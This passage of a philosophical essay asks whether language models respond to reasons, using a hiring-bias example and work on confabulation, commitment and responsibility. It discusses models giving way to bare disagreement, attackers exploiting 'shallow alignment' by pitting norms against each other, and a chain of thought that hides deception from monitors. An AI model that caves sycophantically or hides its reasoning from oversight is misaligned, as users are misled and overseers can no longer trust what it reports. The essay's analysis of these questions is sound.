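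The usual objection is that a system could produce the right pattern without caring about the reasons behind it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. On this view, which follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, a committed person is prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests without giving it that kind of commitment. Fleig-Goldstein cites Millière's complaint that this training produces only "shallow alignment", which attackers exploit by setting one norm, such as honesty, against another, such as avoiding harm.

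A defender of the pattern standard can answer that a conflict between norms is one more case to test. A model that behaves well only until honesty and harmlessness conflict doesn't have the right pattern, so the failure is a reason to test more broadly. But nobody can test every case. The firm has to judge how well a good record predicts the model's recommendations for applicants unlike those in the test, and it could judge better if it knew how the model arrived at its recommendations.

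### Giving and taking reasons with others

Doris accepts that people are often ignorant about themselves, but thinks they can make up for it by talking to one another. A friend may notice that someone is always downcast after a day at their "dream job". Doris's main example is psychotherapy. Talking to a therapist helps many people live more as they want to, even though their insights into themselves may be wrong. The theory behind the treatment makes little difference, but a good relationship with the therapist is associated with success.

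From such cases he develops a dialogic theory of agency. People explain themselves to others, see how others respond, and adjust both their stories and their behaviour. Through this exchange they come to live by their values, which he sums up as "agents are negotiations". For example, a woman who tells others that she keeps her promises may keep one partly because she has said so.

Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning is a social skill that evolved for persuading others. In their theory, people produce lazy, one-sided arguments but judge other people's arguments more strictly, so reasoning should work best in a discussion between people who disagree. If they are right, psychologists who ask a lone shopper to justify her choice of stockings are observing reasoning in conditions that suit it badly.

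Even an invented reason can start a useful discussion. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) gives the example of a company director who hires Tim over Arya and explains that he was more confident and had more relevant experience. But Arya did just as well in the interview and had just as much experience, and the director's choice came from a bias she is unaware of. Her explanation is a confabulation, but a colleague can check it by comparing the two CVs. If she had said that she picked at random, the colleague would have had less to challenge. Bortolotti concedes that "I don't know" might invite just as much discussion, if the director meant that there was an answer to look for.

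The weakness of this standard is that people can agree on something false. Doris himself writes that such explanations need to satisfy listeners more than they need to be accurate. The philosopher Mark Alfano, in a commentary on Doris, describes a "vicious echoer" who talks a partner into an unflattering or even incoherent view of herself. Ruth's colleagues might instead reassure her, if they share her bias and find her explanation sensible. A model that has learned to produce answers its raters like may be especially prone to agreeing too easily.

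To meet the standard, then, a person has to change her mind because an objection is good, rather than give in because somebody objected. The two can look the same in a single conversation. Suppose a chooser misreads Helen's four years of experience as one and therefore recommends Daniel. The table gives invented figures for how often four choosers change their recommendation after two kinds of objection.

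| Chooser | Objector points out the misread figure | Objector says only "I disagree" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Model that gives in | 93% | 91% | 2 points |
| Model that won't budge | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Model that takes correction | 90% | 25% | 65 points |

The difference in the last column measures how much the content of the objection matters:

responsiveness to argument = P(changes | sound objection) − P(changes | bare disagreement)

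The model that gives in ends up with the better answer more often than Ruth does, but it would abandon a correct answer almost as readily. A chooser needn't ignore bare disagreement, because it is a reason to check the file again, and checking may reveal the mistake. The experimenter should also try fallacious arguments, since a chooser might resist bare disagreement but give in to anything that sounds like an argument.

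Her later behavior is further evidence of whether she understood the correction. If she did, she should read the dates more carefully in the next file, and she should refuse to go back to Daniel if a second person urges her to without giving a new reason.

The evidence on models is incomplete. The blogger timfduffy claims in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?* that whether a model is convinced depends on the argument's strength, but offers no data. Most of the models Wu tested gave way when a user merely disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because on an easy question their model usually dropped a planted wrong answer and kept its own correct one. But neither study compared good arguments with bad ones, which is necessary to tell correction from giving in.

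Even a model that responds well to correction may not retain it, so in practice the firm may be the one that learns. Ruth can apply a correction about one applicant to the next, but an ordinary chat model starts a new conversation without the correction unless the firm adds it to the instructions or the developer retrains the model.

### Living up to the reasons one gives

A reason can also work as a commitment. *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) distinguishes mindreading, or trying to work out what someone thought or wanted, from mindshaping, or helping to make a mind fit a description of it. Adults shape minds when they teach children what to think and how to act. When Ruth says she values experience, she describes a past decision and also gives people something to hold her to.

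Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper who chooses a pair of stockings entirely because of its position but says she chose it for the knit. From then on she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends it to her friends. Strijbos and de Bruin think she was wrong about how she came to her judgement, but has since made it true that she prefers this knit. She has therefore earned the right to speak with authority about that preference.

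Sincerity isn't enough to earn that authority. In another of Strijbos and de Bruin's examples, a parent repeatedly concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. The philosopher Richard Moran thinks people have authority over their beliefs because they make up their own minds by weighing reasons, but the parent has already done that several times. Strijbos and de Bruin prefer Victoria McGeer's view that people must also manage the habits and surroundings that lead them astray. If a dirty desk makes moral judgements harsher, as one experiment suggested, courts could make rules about the state of judges' desks. Similarly, Ruth could ask someone to cover the names on the files.

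Experiments on confabulation seldom follow participants afterwards, so it is unclear how many people act consistently with the reasons they invent. In Johansson and colleagues' repeated card experiment, defending a face they had not chosen may have changed some people's preferences, but changing a preference for a face is very different from applying a principle consistently.

Bortolotti objects that it is an "implausibly demanding requirement" for self-knowledge that a person's later behaviour should match what she says about her attitudes. A shopper who praises one pair for its softness and buys a rougher pair next time may simply have unstable tastes, though she still knew which pair she had chosen. This is a fair defence of the shopper, but a manager has less excuse for such changes. If Ruth rejected Helen for lack of experience, the next applicant can reasonably expect Ruth to apply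 the same criterion.

The standard may also be too lenient. Suppose Ruth resolves to value experience equally in men and women, and succeeds. Her explanation is now a good guide to her future decisions, but it is still a false account of the decision not to give Helen the job. Strijbos and de Bruin don't deny this, and say the past counts as well as the future.

Bortolotti argues that confabulation can help people persevere and achieve their goals, because giving reasons for their choices lets them see themselves as competent and coherent. She cites research in which graduates who played down the inconsistency of their job preferences were more likely to get desirable offers. She also warns that someone who invents one reason often takes on other false beliefs to go with it, such as the director's belief that Arya was less confident than Tim. In that case the director benefits, but much of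 the harm falls on Arya. The benefit to the speaker's morale has no obvious counterpart in a language model, although a model's invented reason could still give users something to check.

Models' behaviour partly matches the reasons they give. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanations made its later answers easier to predict, which would be unlikely if the explanations were unrelated to its behaviour. But GPT-5.2 broke its own principle against active measures when the researchers swapped the men and the women. Writing out reasons also seems to make some models more consistent within a conversation, since DeepSeek-R1 was far less likely to accept a false account of its choice when it had already explained that choice.

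An experimenter could test this in the firm's model by showing it a reason it gave yesterday, along with some new files, and checking whether its recommendations follow the reason. She should also show it reasons it never gave and would not normally give. If it follows those just as readily, it is following whatever text it is given rather than keeping a commitment of its own, though that may suit the firm.

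### What the standard is for

The colleagues' disagreement is easier to resolve once they say what they want to do with the answer.

In judging whether the model is a rational agent, the pattern of its choices matters most. The fire officer who ordered his crew out was responding to good reasons before he could say what they were, so rational agency can't require accurate self-knowledge. Taking correction matters to the extent that a sound objection contains a new reason. A model that ignored every such objection would be failing to respond to some reasons, just as it would if it ignored what was in the files.

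Holding an agent responsible requires more. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a responsible agent may make mistakes, as long as others can get it to recognise them and respond appropriately. We repair a faulty thermostat, but blaming it would make no sense. People also have reasons to want to be held responsible. A driver who pleads incompetence might avoid a speeding fine but could lose his licence.

Researchers can't yet reliably read beliefs or intentions from a model's internal states, so Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test. The test is whether a system can keep performing as well as its limits allow by changing its strategy when those limits change. A chess player who runs short of time, for example, might stop calculating long lines and rely on rules of thumb. He holds that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for being committed to a goal. The capacity is easier to test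 for than an intention. A sceptic could still question whether a route planner is committed to a goal just because it switches to a method that uses less power when its battery runs low.

*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, suggests that people used to treat giving reasons and being answerable for them as one ability because everything that could give reasons was also answerable for them. Language models may be able to give reasons without being answerable. One commenter replies that models can't make amends or pay penalties and have no continuing existence. timfduffy disagrees. He thinks models meet most or all of the conditions for moral responsibility, and he leans towards holding the particular running copy responsible. He would still generally leave legal accountability with the developer, the company running the model or the user. On either view, if the firm's model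 wrongs Helen, the apology and any compensation will have to come from people.

Relying on an explanation requires a different standard, which depends on who is relying on it. If the firm tells Helen that she lacked experience, she may spend two years gaining some, and that effort would be wasted if the model had rejected her for being a woman. She needs an explanation that accurately states what decided her case. The firm can check this more reliably by swapping the names, but Helen can't run that test.

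A doctor may be able to use a model's explanation without knowing whether it is faithful. In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging models' explanations partly by their "actionability", meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. She could then assess the explanation as an argument and check its description of a scan against the scan itself.

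The paper presents usefulness as a complement to faithfulness and warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems to conflict with its advice to treat explanations as arguments rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. The two may be compatible if the warning applies only to readers who can't check the argument themselves. For example, a layperson may find technical language convincing and miss a flaw that a doctor would spot.

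Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry about explanations that make wrong answers look right. They suggest comparing people's decisions with and without an explanation, though they report no such experiment. Suppose that doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly on their own. With the model's explanation, they get 90% right when the model is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the model is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the doctors' accuracy will be:

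accuracy with explanations = 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)

This is higher than 80% only if *p* is more than two thirds. With a model that is right 85% of the time, the doctors would reach 85.5%, but with one that is right 60% of the time they would fall to 78%. Whether the same persuasive style helps or harms a hospital's patients would therefore depend on how often the model used there is right.

Faithfulness matters most for oversight, meaning checking a model for dangerous behaviour. A developer who reads a model's chain of thought for signs of deception can't detect it from a helpful argument that leaves it out. She also can't count on this method improving as models do, since OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

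### Asking more of models than of people

One argument for holding models to a higher standard is that a single model may replace many people. Suppose Helen applies to five firms, and each has a 10% chance of using a decision-maker biased enough to reject her. If the firms employ five managers whose biases are independent, the chance that all five are biased is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five firms use the same model, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of biased rejections is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared model, either all five firms reject her because of bias or none do. Managers who grew up in the same culture will share some biases, so the real difference is smaller.

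People also have less other evidence to go on when judging a model than when judging a person. Ruth's employer has seen her work for years, can speak to her referees and knows a good deal about how people behave. A model's good record in one task is a weaker guide to how it will do in another than a person's would be, because its mistakes may differ from a person's. A model also can't lose its job or pay damages, so the threat of a penalty gives less protection and checks before use are more important.

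Finally, developers can rerun a model's decision, look at the activations behind it and train the model to report its preferences more accurately, none of which anyone can do with Ruth. When a check is easy and might prevent harm, a firm has little excuse for skipping it, even if nobody could run the same check on a person.

But a higher standard can also harm people. Suppose the model's recommendation depends on sex in 4% of close contests and Ruth's does in 10%. If the firm rejects the model because its explanations are unreliable and goes back to Ruth, more women like Helen will lose out. A firm should compare the model with whoever would otherwise make the decision. Ruth's explanations may be no better than the model's, and her colleagues may be more easily persuaded by them because they know and like her.

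Being able to rerun a model easily also weakens the case for demanding good explanations from it. Ruth's employer asks her for reasons partly because he can't see what she would have done with the names swapped. With the model, the firm can swap the names and rerun it. If developers met strict demands for explanations by training models to write what raters find convincing, the explanations could become more plausible without becoming more faithful.

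The arguments from scale, shared errors and missing evidence concern the risks of using a model. They support testing it more thoroughly than Ruth before it makes decisions that affect thousands of people. But they are no reason to define responding to reasons more strictly for models, because an ability doesn't become less real when a thousand firms use it. Requiring perfect self-knowledge from the model, but not from Ruth, before counting it as rational would be anthropocentric bias, whereas a regulator could require more test results from the model without being biased.

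The table shows how people and models do on each standard, and the purposes it suits.

| Standard | Ordinary people | Language models | Purposes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what moved one | Often accurate about the main considerations, poor on influences that nobody would count as reasons | Sometimes accurate about particular preferences, especially after training, but poor on general tendencies | Oversight, and explaining a decision to someone who wants to challenge it |
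| Choosing in the right pattern | Mostly, with lapses in close cases and under some wordings | Varies widely with the model and the task | Calling something a rational agent, and checking hiring decisions for bias |
| Giving and taking reasons | Often in discussion, less well alone | Many give way to bare disagreement, and the studies discussed here didn't compare good arguments with bad | Holding an agent responsible, and decisions that people and models make together, as in medicine |
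| Living up to the reasons one gives | Uncertain, because few experiments follow people afterwards | Partly, but little carries over to a new conversation unless someone supplies it | Holding an agent to its word, and predicting its later decisions |
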